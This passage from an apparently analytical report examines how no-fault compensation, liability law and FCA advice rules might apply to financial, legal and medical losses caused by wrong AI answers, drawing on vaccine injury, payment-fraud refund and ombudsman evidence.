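The vaccine scheme takes two to three years, which is less impressive, though Rizek describes it as faster than other injury claims. HRSA's figures also show that payments to petitioners' lawyers rose from about 10 cents for every dollar of compensation in 2016 to 45 cents in 2025. These figures exclude the costs of the government's lawyers, the medical reviewers and the court, so the scheme may now be no cheaper to run than the malpractice system was.

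The most likely explanation is that claims have become smaller but not much simpler. In 2017 the government added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to the table, and by 2025 the average award had fallen to about $138,000. A petitioner with a shoulder injury still needs a lawyer, medical records and perhaps an expert. Comparison with New Zealand suggests that not requiring proof of fault saves less than letting an office decide claims without lawyers on both sides. This matters for AI advice because many losses would be far below $138,000.

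### The damaged eye under existing schemes

No existing scheme would clearly compensate the woman who waited two weeks after an assistant's false reassurance and lost part of her sight, even if she lived in a country with a no-fault scheme.

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) does not treat a retinal detachment caused by ageing as an accident. If a doctor's mistaken advice delayed a patient's treatment for one, she could claim for a treatment injury, but only for the sight she lost through the delay. If a chatbot made the same mistake, ACC would not cover her, because an AI assistant is not a registered health professional. She could still sue the provider, since the ban on lawsuits applies only to injuries that ACC covers, but she would have to prove carelessness, which is difficult.

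The Swedish test fits her case better. An experienced eye specialist would know that sudden flashes with new dark spots need an urgent examination, so the delay was avoidable. But Swedish patient insurance covers only healthcare, and she never saw a healthcare provider. A new scheme could use the same test without that restriction, though it would have to decide what information the specialist is assumed to have. The fair comparison is with a specialist who could read the woman's typed description and ask her questions but could not examine her eye.

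### A table of injuries from AI advice

A vaccine-style scheme would let her skip even that argument if her injury appeared on a table. An entry for her case might look like this, next to the one for anaphylaxis:

| Part of the entry | Anaphylaxis after a vaccine | Sight loss after an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A dose of a covered vaccine | An answer from a covered assistant that sudden flashes and new dark spots are harmless |
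| Injury | A severe allergic reaction that fits the table's definition | Loss of sight from a detached retina, confirmed by an eye specialist |
| Timing | First symptom within four hours | Treatment delayed by, say, two days to four weeks |
| Defence | Another cause explains the reaction | The retina had already detached beyond repair, or she would have waited anyway |

The entry is quick to write, but justifying it takes evidence, which is plentiful for vaccines. Manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses of covered vaccines in the United States between 2006 and 2024. Doses are standardised, and medical records normally show who received one and when. Researchers can compare vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated people to see whether an illness is more common in the days after a dose. The advisory commission ranks controlled studies of this kind near the top of its list of evidence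 and individual case reports near the bottom.

Most evidence of injury from AI advice is near the bottom of that list. Nobody outside the companies can count how many people described flashes in one eye to a chatbot last year, or how many were told not to worry. Even providers that keep every conversation rarely know what happened to the user afterward, because the conversations aren't linked to hospital records. Two people can also get different answers to the same question on the same day, and a new model may replace the old one before a study is finished.

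Tests such as the one of ChatGPT Health measure wrong answers, not injuries. Unlike a vaccine, which acts on the body directly, advice does harm only if somebody follows it. Some people ignore a reassuring answer and go to hospital. Others would have waited two weeks without asking anyone, and their bad outcome would look the same as the woman's. To measure the harm the assistant added, researchers would need to know what similar people do without one.

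But part of her case rests on much better evidence. Eye surgeons know a good deal about how results differ between patients treated before and after the centre of the retina detaches. The missing evidence is that the AI's answer caused the delay. A legislature could presume this whenever the conversation shows a reassuring answer and the user then waited, leaving the provider to prove otherwise. Such a presumption would have a precedent, since HRSA acknowledges that conditions go on the vaccine table for policy reasons as well as scientific ones. It would work for a handful of emergencies with well-known warning signs, such as strokes, heart attacks and detached retinas, but would be much harder to defend for a vague complaint like tiredness, which has hundreds of possible causes and usually gets better by itself.

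Someone would also have to protect the list from bias, since AI companies would benefit from a short one and claimants' lawyers from a long one. Kennedy's efforts show how much the list depends on who appoints the experts.

The exchange may not appeal to AI companies either. In 1986, vaccine makers faced lawsuits serious enough to drive them out of a business the public needed them to stay in. A chatbot provider faces few successful claims over bad advice, so it would gain little from legal protection. The lawsuits over deaths could change that. A government could also follow Sweden and make the companies pay for a scheme while leaving users free to sue.

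### Losses of money

None of these schemes would help the man who lost £18,000 to tax or the woman who missed her tribunal deadline, because they pay for lost earnings and other costs only when these result from a physical injury or, in some schemes, certain kinds of mental injury. The couple with the burst pipe would also get nothing, because the agent's mistake injured nobody.

A new scheme for financial losses would not need a medical-style table in the pension case, since arithmetic gives the loss. The Swedish test, which compares the answer with what an experienced specialist would have said, would also work quite well. A good tax adviser would have warned the man about the higher band, a good employment adviser would have checked the date of the dismissal, and a good broker would have started the new insurance before ending the old one. The scheme would pay without proof that the provider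 was careless, but it would still require proof that the answer or action was wrong.

The scheme would have to drop the hindsight rule used for treatment. Hindsight helps to identify a safer operation that was available at the time of a nerve injury. But after a share fund falls by a fifth, hindsight always identifies something better, because even an ordinary savings account looks like a less risky way to meet the investor's needs. The scheme would therefore owe him his £5,000 under that rule.

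## When a wrong AI answer counts as advice that caused a loss

The man with the pension and the disappointed investor both followed an AI answer and lost money. To pay one and refuse the other, a scheme has to decide whether the assistant gave advice, whether the advice was wrong and whether it caused the loss. British financial law defines advice in some detail, but Parliament wrote the definition with human advisers in mind.

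### Information, guidance and regulated advice

A company needs permission to carry on certain financial activities, such as recommending shares, by way of business, which Mills explains as doing them continuously and for commercial purposes. Someone who recommends a share to a friend in the pub doesn't need permission. Carrying on these activities by way of business without permission is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The line between activities that need permission and those that don't is called the regulatory perimeter.

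The FCA's *PERG 8 Financial promotion and related activities* distinguishes regulated investment advice from information and guidance. Information means facts and figures, such as a share price or a product's terms. Regulated advice contains an opinion on whether somebody should buy, sell or hold a particular investment. Guidance is a looser term for help that falls between the two. It can narrow a person's options, and it includes what the FCA calls generic advice, such as a view that Japan is a better place to invest than Europe.

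A personal recommendation is regulated advice that the adviser presents as suitable for one person or bases on that person's circumstances. A firm that already has permission for other financial business, such as a bank, generally needs permission to advise only if it makes personal recommendations. A wider test applies to a company with no permission at all, and under it any opinion on the merits of a particular investment can count as regulated advice. An AI company with no permission could therefore break the law by giving an answer that a bank could safely publish on its website.

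### One conversation in three categories

Suppose the investor with £25,000 first asks what a share fund is and what it costs. The answer is information. He then says he won't need the money for fifteen years and asks whether shares or bonds would suit him better. An answer in favour of shares is guidance, even though it takes account of his circumstances, because it doesn't identify a particular investment.

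Finally he asks which fund to buy, and the assistant names one and explains why it suits him. That answer has all the elements of both regulated advice and a personal recommendation. It may also change the status of the previous answer, since the FCA says generic advice can become part of the regulated advice it leads to. The whole exchange might take three minutes, and he would see nothing on the screen to show that it had changed category.

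The pension case probably wouldn't get that far. The man asked a factual question about tax, and the FCA does not count advice on the tax treatment of a transaction as regulated advice unless it includes a recommendation to buy, sell or hold. The ombudsman could still consider the same mistake by an authorised adviser, because it also covers work connected with the adviser's regulated business. Employment deadlines and eye symptoms fall outside financial regulation. A scheme that copied this boundary would consider the investor's complaint, which ought to fail, but not the pension complaint.

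### The argument that assistants already give regulated advice

Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, asked several widely available models for financial advice and challenged the FCA's view that their users are not receiving regulated advice. Critics can draw on the FCA's own guidance, which treats advice from interactive software in the same way as advice from a person. If software produces buy, sell or hold signals for particular investments, the FCA generally regards them as advice from whoever is responsible for the software. It also regards almost any response to a request for a recommendation as likely to be advice.

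A caveat at the end of an answer doesn't necessarily stop it from counting as advice. In one of the FCA's examples of possible advice, the speaker says an investment is a very good buy but declines to decide for the client because the speaker doesn't know the client's current finances. Many chatbot answers end with a similar caveat. The key question is whether an impartial observer would think the customer could reasonably have understood the answer as advice.

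The FCA nevertheless maintains that general-purpose assistants are outside its regulatory perimeter. In its March 2026 perimeter report, it says these tools "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice", and contrasts them with a model deployed specifically to give such advice, which would probably be inside. FCA executive David Geale took the same position before a House of Lords committee, but conceded that with recommendations "it starts to get blurry", according to Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*.

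The FCA has respectable arguments on its side. Its guidance makes an exception where users control the software's settings and inputs so fully that the signals are effectively their own, and someone who types in a detailed investment strategy might qualify. Special rules also apply to newspapers and some information services. These arguments work well when a student asks how bonds work, but are much weaker when an assistant has asked a man about his savings and then named a fund, because whether something is advice under the guidance depends mostly on the exchange itself, whatever the software's general purpose. Fatchett's challenge looks justified for answers of that kind, though the guidance doesn't bind the courts and Mills has recommended that the FCA reconsider the question.

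Showing that a wrong AI answer was regulated advice would do little for users, because the compulsory ombudsman scheme and the compensation fund cover only authorised firms. A provider that gave regulated advice without permission would be committing an offence, but its users could not turn to either scheme. Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026) reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service treats advice from AI platforms as outside its remit.

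In *Adams v Options* (2021), the Court of Appeal let a man undo his contract with an authorised pension company because an unauthorised introducer had advised him to enter it. An investor who bought a fund on a chatbot's recommendation could try the same argument against the platform that sold it. If the platform knew nothing about the conversation, it could ask the court to uphold the sale and would have a good chance of succeeding.

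### Adviser, product or publication

Courts have to classify AI answers too, including answers about law and health. There are three obvious comparisons:

| | Adviser | Product | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The skill and care of a competent adviser | The safety people are entitled to expect, with no need to prove carelessness | Usually no duty to readers to check every statement |
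| Why it fits | The answer responds to one person's facts | A company releases the same software to millions | The output is words, and the reader decides what to do |
| Why it doesn't | No human formed the opinion or agreed to advise this user | The law covers injury and property damage, not lost money | The answer is new and may be meant for one reader |

In *Chatbots duty of care*, the barrister Jasper Wong argues that providers should be treated as advisers, and that their duty should depend heavily on what they have told people their chatbots can do. A company that markets an "intelligent assistant" might have to provide help as good as a human secretary's. Wong thinks a general disclaimer should not remove the duty altogether, since it would not do so for a human who gave detailed legal advice for a fee. But he doubts that a provider should be responsible for everything a user can trick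 a chatbot into producing.

This leaves the expected level of skill uncertain. A good secretary would find the right page on the tax authority's website, whereas a tax adviser would ask how much other income the man had. A provider that advertises its model's results in professional exams has little ground to object when somebody compares the model's answers with a professional's.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is more cautious and thinks a court is unlikely to treat the developer of a model or application as making a statement to the chatbot's users, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. A business that uses a chatbot to speak to its own customers is a more natural defendant. A provider that clearly labels output as AI-generated and unreviewed is less likely to be responsible for what it says, though it may still have implied something about how well it tested the tool. The taskforce's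 statement doesn't bind judges, and Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team had avoided saying what the law should be.

Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that British product liability law probably doesn't cover pure software, though the Law Commission intends to review this. Even if the law changed, it would be hard to say what makes an assistant defective, because no one has settled how many mistakes are too many. Most people expect an assistant to make some, whereas nobody would accept a kettle that gave its owner an electric shock once in every twenty uses.

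Publishers have the lightest duties. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two Americans needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and an appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Readers of an encyclopedia all get the same text, and the publisher knows nothing about them. A search engine is further from giving advice when it only shows links to other people's pages. An assistant that combines those pages into an answer about one person's pension is closer to giving advice.

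A worked example from the FCA shows why the audience matters. A firm that publishes a list of "Best Buy" funds in a newsletter on its website is not making a personal recommendation, but it is making one if it drops a fund from the list and writes to every customer who holds that fund. The same distinction would work for AI. A general explanation of pension tax is like a publication, while an answer based on the man's age and savings is more like advice. The couple's agent is more like a careless broker than either of these, because it cancelled their policy instead of telling them anything.

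### Whether the answer was wrong

A caseworker has to judge an answer against what the user typed, and users leave things out. Missing details hardly matter in the pension case, since the size of a withdrawal affects the tax on almost any pot of £120,000, but they could decide the deadline case. The answer of six months was right for someone dismissed in October, but the woman was dismissed in August. If she never mentioned the date, a provider would call the answer correct but general. An employment adviser would have asked when she lost her job, and by that standard failing to ask was the mistake.

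The best evidence is the complete original conversation. A screenshot of the last answer could omit an earlier message telling the assistant to assume that the money was tax-free. A caseworker would also need any web pages the assistant consulted and any details it had saved from earlier chats. Asking the assistant the same question again won't settle much, because it may give a different answer five minutes later, and the provider may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.

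If the scheme requires carelessness as well as error, the provider's records become important. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends preserving audit logs, metadata and testing documents. If the provider has kept the old model, an expert could ask it the pension question a thousand times. Nine hundred wrong answers would suggest that ordinary testing should have caught the problem, while two would suggest that the man had received a rare error.

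### Whether the user should have trusted it

A claim for negligent misrepresentation depends partly on whether it was reasonable to rely on the statement. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found that it was. Providers will point to their warning that AI can make mistakes, but a warning that appears under every answer doesn't help anyone work out which answers to check. A sentence beside the answer telling the man to check his tax band before withdrawing anything would be a far better defence.

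Some users plainly trust AI too much. In the FCA's survey of young investors, 38% thought it acceptable to invest on the basis of AI output alone, according to Katten's *Charlotte Hill discusses FCA findings on young investors*. Such reliance isn't necessarily reasonable just because it is common, but providers know about it, and a company that knows its warning isn't working has less excuse for relying on that warning.

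Courts can also reduce damages when claimants are partly to blame, under the rule of contributory negligence. The Taskforce thinks the rule could apply to someone who ignores an AI system's warnings, and Pinsent Masons quotes its view that the rule "can reduce but not extinguish liability". Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the Taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists. The man with the pension did not know of any such danger, and Enyo Law reports that courts are less likely to blame a non-commercial user than a business.

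To settle what the man saw, the provider would have to produce the screen as it looked on the day, not as it looks now, including the wording and position of any warning. It would also help to know whether he opened the sources the assistant cited.

### What the user would have done otherwise

The man must also show that he would have acted differently if the answer had been right. If he needed the whole £120,000 to pay off a debt that week, he would have paid the higher tax anyway. His own messages may show what he would have done, and they are unusually good evidence because he wrote them before he had any reason to make a claim. Bank records would help too. If the money sat in a savings account for a year afterwards, he probably didn't need it all at once.

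Pension companies have to give customers risk warnings before paying out, so the man's pension company may well have sent him a letter about the tax. The chatbot's provider would argue that if he ignored the letter, he would have ignored a correct answer too. He might reply that he asked the chatbot because he couldn't understand the letter. The dates of the letter, the chat and the withdrawal would show whether his explanation is possible, but not whether it is true.

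Now suppose he asked three assistants, all three gave wrong answers, and any two would have convinced him. Each provider could truthfully say that he would have gone ahead without its answer. In some cases where several careless parties contribute to one harm, English law treats a party's material contribution to the damage as enough to establish causation. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why this rule shouldn't apply to AI.

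Missing logs are a more ordinary problem. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce suggests courts could draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records, or view the claimant's evidence more generously. That is fair if a provider deleted the conversation after receiving a complaint, but not if it was following the user's choice to delete the conversation or use a private mode. Forcing providers to keep every conversation for the six years in which a user may be able to complain would preserve the evidence, but it would also create an enormous store of private questions about health and debt. Giving users a verified copy to keep would be less intrusive, although people are unlikely to save one before they know that something has gone wrong.

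### What the pension claim is worth

The man can claim at most £18,000 for the extra tax. His question was about tax, so the provider shouldn't also have to repay the withdrawn cash if he had put it into a friend's restaurant and lost it, even if he would never have withdrawn it without the wrong answer.

The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Khan v Meadows* (2021). A doctor had wrongly led a woman to believe that she did not carry the gene for haemophilia, and she had a son with haemophilia and autism. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the haemophilia. The court allowed her the extra costs of the haemophilia but not of the autism, because the consultation had concerned only the haemophilia gene.

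The remaining doubts about the pension case can be expressed as percentages. Say there is a 60% chance that the man would have followed correct advice, and that his own carelessness justifies a 25% reduction. Both figures are invented. A proportional award would be:

£18,000 × 0.6 × 0.75 = £8,100

An English court would normally ask instead whether he would probably have followed the advice. A 60% chance is enough, so the court would treat the point as certain and award £18,000 × 0.75 = £13,500. An ombudsman who approached the facts in the same way could award the same amount, or the full £18,000 after deciding that he had not been careless. If the court or the ombudsman decided that he should never have relied on the answer, he would get nothing.

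The table shows how much the method matters. Every figure includes the 25% reduction.

| Chance he would have followed correct advice | Proportional award | All-or-nothing award |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | £5,400 | Nothing |
| 60% | £8,100 | £13,500 |
| 90% | £12,150 | £13,500 |

An all-or-nothing award is easier to explain to one man, and he is unlikely to be satisfied with £8,100 if he is sure he would have followed correct advice. But an assistant can give the same wrong answer to a hundred men. If each had a 60% chance of following correct advice, the mistake cost about sixty of them money, and their claims total £810,000 after the reduction. Proportional awards to all hundred also total £810,000, though they underpay sixty men and pay forty whom the mistake cost nothing. All-or-nothing awards total £1.35 million. If the chance were 40%, the provider would pay nothing under the all-or-nothing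 approach, although the mistake would have cost about forty men £540,000 in total.

English courts do award a percentage of the loss when the outcome depended on somebody else's decision. If the woman in the deadline case would have contacted Acas in time and had a 60% chance of winning her £9,000, a court could award £5,400. Medical cases are different. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for the lost chance because he probably would not have survived ten years even with prompt treatment. The same rule would apply to the woman with the damaged eye if prompt surgery had offered her only a 45% chance of keeping the sight she lost.

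### Bad advice and bad luck

The market-loss case meets several of these tests. The investor relied on the answer, would not have bought the fund without it and is £5,000 worse off. His claim fails only because the suggestion was sound. Anyone judging the answer has to use what was knowable when he got it, and a competent adviser might well have suggested the same fund to someone investing for fifteen years.

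But if he had told the assistant that he needed the £25,000 for a house deposit in eight months, he should win. The fund and the £5,000 fall would be the same, but the suggestion would have been bad because he had no time to wait for a recovery. If the market had risen by a fifth instead, the advice would have been just as bad, but he would have made £5,000 and had no loss to claim for. He probably wouldn't have known that he had taken a foolish risk.

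A small mistake in otherwise sound advice shouldn't entitle the investor to compensation for bad luck either. Suppose the assistant gave the fund's annual charge as 0.1% when it was 0.3%. Over four months, the difference on £25,000 is about £17. If he would have bought a similar fund anyway, the error cost him £17, and the fall in the stock market caused the other £4,983 of his loss.

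## Moral hazard among users, AI companies and claims firms

If a scheme refunded a disappointed investor's £5,000 but let him keep any gains, he would have good reason to pick something riskier next time. This is moral hazard. It could also lead users to stop checking answers, and AI companies to leave faults in place if other companies share the cost of compensation. Claims firms, which bring complaints in return for part of the compensation, might file weak cases if losing costs them nothing.

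*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo on compulsory insurance for AI companies, distinguishes carelessness by insured companies from the extra claims people bring when they see that a company can pay. Extra claims are not necessarily bad, since some come from people who would otherwise have gone without compensation they deserved.

### What a fix is worth to a provider

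A provider that cares only about money will fix a fault when the fix costs less than it saves. The saving depends on how much of the compensation the provider would have paid:

Provider's saving = awards prevented × share of awards the provider pays

Suppose better testing of pension answers costs £2 million a year and prevents £5 million of awards. The testing saves £3 million overall, but whether it happens depends on who pays the awards.

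| How users are compensated | Provider's saving | Provider's gain after paying for the fix |
|---|---|---|
| They get nothing | None | –£2m |
| Pooled levy, of which the provider pays 20% | £1m | –£1m |
| Each provider pays for its own claims | £5m | £3m |

The provider fixes the fault only if it bears more than 40% of the awards. Under the pooled levy, £4 million of the saving would go to its competitors, so it leaves the fault alone. It would do the same if users got no compensation, which is close to the position today. A pooled levy therefore reduces a provider's incentive to fix faults only if it replaces an arrangement that gave the provider a stronger incentive.

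Case fees can change whether a provider pays for the fix. The £5 million might consist of 500 awards of £10,000 or 5,000 awards of £1,000. The ombudsman charges £680 a case, so fees would be £340,000 for 500 cases and £3.4 million for 5,000. A provider paying 20% of the awards and all its own fees would save £4.4 million by preventing the 5,000 small claims, so it would pay for the fix. It would save only £1.34 million by preventing the 500 large ones.

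The model also assumes that people who lose money make a claim. If only half do, £5 million of awards represents £10 million of losses, and a £7 million fix that prevented those losses would benefit the public but not the provider, even if the provider paid for all its own claims. Low claim rates are a realistic worry, since 49% of British victims of payment fraud who got no refund had never tried to get one, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025).

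### Britain's compulsory refunds for payment fraud

The most useful British evidence on moral hazard comes from authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as their builder and supplying new bank details. Consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Banks that had joined a voluntary code refunded 68% of their customers' losses that year, while most other payment firms refunded far less.

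Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims, normally within five business days. The rules include several protections against carelessness:

| Rule | Terms |
|---|---|
| Cap | £85,000 per claim |
| Excess | Up to £100, if the customer's bank chooses to charge it |
| Standard of caution | The bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example in ignoring a clear warning or not reporting the scam promptly |
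| Vulnerable customers | No excess or standard of caution if vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves |
| Split | The sending and receiving banks each pay half |
| Exclusions | International payments, payments to crypto exchanges and ordinary disputes about goods or services |

The split was the biggest change for many banks. Previously, the bank that held the criminal's account usually paid nothing, even though it had let the criminal open the account.

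The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the first year. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) uses 25 interviews and data from 23 payment firms that together handle 95% of the relevant transfers. Frontier had no control group because the rules applied to every firm at once.

The value of scams fell by about 21% from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year. The five receiving firms with the highest fraud rates cut them by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut them by at most 23%, and some made no improvement. The care model predicts this pattern, since the worst firms had the most to save. Very high rates often fall somewhat by themselves, so the refund rule may not have caused all of the improvement, but many firms told Frontier that the rule had prompted or sped up their spending on prevention.

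Publicity had much less effect. The regulator had been publishing large banks' fraud records since October 2023, but Frontier Economics found limited evidence that this changed how banks prevented fraud and no clear evidence that customers left banks that performed poorly. Publishing a league table of chatbot errors might therefore be a weak substitute for making providers pay.

### Did customers grow careless?

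Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers became less careful after the rules began. The share of claims from people who had claimed before was already rising, and the rise did not speed up. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, and most of the people interviewed had noticed no change in how careful customers were. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), using data up to March 2026, saw no sign that people had become significantly less cautious.

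These tests are not very sensitive. Frontier could spot a repeat claimant only if both claims went to the same firm, and nobody had recorded rejections for carelessness before the rules began. The rejection rate also reflects banks' policies more than customers' behaviour. One firm turned down 32% of claims for lack of caution, while most larger firms turned down fewer than 1%. Some firms said that gross negligence was so hard to prove that they rarely or never used the exception. In the first quarter of 2026 the overall rate fell to 2%, which could mean that customers were more careful or that more banks had stopped using the exception.

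Another difficulty is that only about 24% of adults had heard of the refund policy in August 2025, and the rest were unlikely to be taking risks because of it. Such risk-taking could grow as more people receive refunds. Among victims who had got money back, 53% were confident of being repaid if it happened again, compared with 27% of all adults.

Some banks think customers are already taking less care. One told Frontier that a customer buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace now has no reason to check the seller. The monthly number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 after the rules began, but rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of small purchase scams, where the banks expected carelessness to appear first. But criminals may also have been asking victims for several small payments instead of one large one, so the increase does not prove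 that customers have become less careful.

False claims are a related worry. Suspected cases rose from 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, and the whole increase was at medium-sized and large firms that had stayed outside the voluntary code. Banks confirmed only 0.2% of claims as false and rejected them, though a claimant's first false claim is hard to detect in five days.

The evidence that banks took more care is fairly good, but the evidence that customers did not become less careful is weak. The finding about banks should apply reasonably well to AI providers. Just as a bank can stop a suspicious payment, a provider can test its assistant on pension tax before millions of people ask about it. However, a scam usually leads to a claim within months, while a user might discover a pension mistake years later, after the provider has replaced the model and the people responsible for it have moved to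 other jobs.

The finding about customers is harder to apply. Users can check a tax rate more easily than a stranger's identity, so a scheme could reduce their caution more. But many already wrongly believe they are protected, so real protection might change their behaviour less than other people's. The man with the pension would also be foolish to skip a ten-minute check just because he might recover his £18,000 after months of correspondence. Users seem more likely to be careless with small, casual questions.

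### Road deaths under no-fault insurance

Under American no-fault car insurance, a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries, and the law limits lawsuits over less serious injuries. If fear of being sued makes people drive more carefully, road deaths should rise when a state adopts no-fault insurance.

In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) estimate that, by reducing drivers' liability, no-fault laws raised road deaths by about 6%. They also find that car insurance in general led to more deaths. Their study covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998 and uses instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating cause from coincidence. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, which covers all states from 1982 to 1994 and allows for the possibility that accident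 rates influenced which states adopted no-fault laws, also links these laws to more fatal accidents.

But Loughran (2001), in *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents*, found no evidence in data from 1967 to 1989 that no-fault laws in 16 states had raised fatal accident rates. A later American study, *On the Road Again*, examines how much insurance states require rather than who pays for accidents. A 1% increase in the required amount was associated with a small rise in road deaths, about 0.1%, between 1982 and 2006.

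A modest increase in deaths seems more likely than none, though this is disputed. An increase would be striking, because careless drivers risk their own lives whatever their insurance covers. An AI company is in no physical danger from a bad answer, so financial incentives might influence it more.

American drivers faced lawsuits before no-fault laws protected them, whereas AI providers rarely pay for bad advice. A no-fault scheme for AI would therefore reduce providers' care mainly if it also stopped lawsuits they have reason to fear, such as those over deaths. A scheme that left users free to sue would carry less of this risk.

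### Savers, banks and start-ups

Deposit insurance is another much-studied case. A saver with £50,000 in a protected account has little reason to ask what the bank does with it, so a reckless bank can attract savings almost as easily as a careful one. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that formal deposit insurance made banking crises more likely, particularly where regulation and legal institutions were weak.

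American savings and loan associations are the best-known example. Many were insolvent in the early 1980s but stayed open and made risky investments with insured deposits. The owners kept any profit, and the insurance fund paid the savers if the investments failed. The cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

An AI start-up that is running out of money poses a similar danger. If a fund would compensate the start-up's users after it collapsed, its owners would lose little by launching an untested pension app, and users would have less reason to choose a sounder company. A large, profitable provider is different because it would have to pay its own claims. Checking small companies' finances before they join a fund would therefore be more useful than trying to make users study the companies' accounts.

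### Claims firms and the ombudsman's charges

Until April 2025, claims firms and other professional representatives could take cases to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service for free. A firm that keeps a quarter of any award and spends £20 preparing each case would receive £50 on average from a weak case with a 10% chance of winning £2,000, so it would make sense to file it. With today's charges of £80 for a win and £260 for a loss, the firm would also pay £242 on average for the same case, so it would not file it.

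The charges can also deter good cases. A case with an 80% chance of winning £400 would, on average, earn a claims firm £80 but incur £116 in charges. Representatives told the ombudsman that they often dropped lower-value cases after charging began, partly because they had to pay the fee in advance.

Representatives brought 2,100 cases in the last three months of 2025, down from 29,300 a year earlier, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers making “fewer but better” complaints to FOS* (2026). But a surge of complaints about car loans ended at about the same time. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2025) received 46,300 complaints of all kinds from July to September 2025, down from 68,000 in the previous quarter. RPC's *FOS Complaints Newsletter* (2026) reports that complaints about car hire purchase fell from 24,300 to 4,300, and links this to a Supreme Court case and the announcement of a compensation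 scheme. That fall of 20,000 would account for nearly all of the drop in total complaints between the two quarters.

The ombudsman's own review of the charges removes the car loan commission cases. It still shows a very large fall:

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from representatives | 85,230 | 7,117 |
| Cases direct from consumers | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Representatives' cases upheld | 25% | 37% (first nine months) |
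| Direct cases upheld | 35% | 30% (first nine months) |

The charges probably deterred many weak cases. Among closed cases brought by representatives, the share that the client or representative had abandoned fell from 19% to 1%. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not suggest any reduction in access to justice.

That conclusion looks too generous. Representatives brought about 78,000 fewer cases, but consumers brought only about 22,000 more themselves. If the uphold rates applied to every case, representatives would have won about 21,000 cases before the charges and 2,600 afterwards, and the number of successful direct cases would hardly have changed. This is a rough estimate, since 38% of representatives' 2025/26 cases were still open, but it suggests that many good claims disappeared along with the bad ones.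 Some of these claimants may have settled with the firm instead.

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, was more cautious in *FOS Plans and Budget 2026/27* (2026). Its members welcomed the fall in speculative claims but thought it too early to judge the size of the effect or whether it would last. They also worried about AI-generated complaints. If a chatbot can write a complaint in a minute, consumers can produce weak cases without a representative, and charging representatives a fee will not stop them.

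Fees should affect representatives in the same way in a scheme for AI advice, where a single error could produce thousands of small claims. Representatives are most likely to drop small claims if they have to pay, and their clients may not know how to complain on their own. A simple form for claims about a fault the provider has already admitted would help these clients more than letting claims firms bring some cases for free.

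### Keeping users and providers careful

An excess makes the claimant bear the first part of the loss. A £100 excess would hardly make anyone more careful with an £18,000 tax bill. It would mainly keep out complaints that cost more to decide than they are worth, such as the dispute over £40 of savings interest. It can also exclude many people. A third of recent fraud victims in the regulator's survey had lost less than £50.

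Making claimants bear a percentage of their loss would give those with larger claims more reason to check the advice. At 10%, the man with the pension would bear £1,800. But leaving people exposed to part of a loss can backfire. In 2007, British savers stood to lose 10% of any protected deposit above £2,000 if their bank failed, and thousands queued to withdraw their money when Northern Rock got into trouble. Within weeks, the government introduced full cover for the first £35,000. Compensation for AI advice carries no risk of a bank run, but a percentage would still make some users pay for mistakes they had no realistic way to detect.

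A cap limits what a scheme can lose on any one claim and gives people with large sums at stake a reason to get a second opinion. More than 99% of reimbursable fraud claims are below the £85,000 cap on reimbursement. A similar limit for AI advice would do little to make most users more cautious, and none of the five cases would reach it.

A duty of caution can deal with obvious recklessness. The payment-fraud evidence suggests that an independent caseworker should apply it, since banks applying the same test reached very different results. A scheme could reasonably reduce an award if a user ignored a specific warning beside the answer, but not if they ignored only a general notice. Vulnerable users might need an exemption like the one for vulnerable fraud victims.

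Experience rating is the most direct remedy for moral hazard among providers. It sets each payer's contribution according to the claims it has caused. In the care model, this raises the provider's share from 20% towards 100%. It works less well for a start-up with three claims, because a bad year might be bad luck. Insurers give a company's own record more weight as evidence builds up, and they can charge less when an inspection finds good testing.

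Recovery from the party at fault has a similar effect. A scheme could pay the user quickly, before the companies settle who was responsible, and then reclaim the money from the company at fault. A fixed split, like the one between banks, is simpler but gives companies less incentive to fix faults. If an app company and a model developer each paid half of the £5 million in awards, either would save £2.5 million by fixing the fault. That would justify the £2 million fix, but if the fix cost £3 million, neither would pay for it alone.

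Exclusions need more care, because people shift to whatever the rules don't cover. Losses from international payment scams, which the refund rules exclude, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics could not tell how much of the increase the rules had caused, though most people interviewed thought criminals had changed tactics. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. If the rules caused the whole rise in these losses, most or all of their net benefit could disappear.

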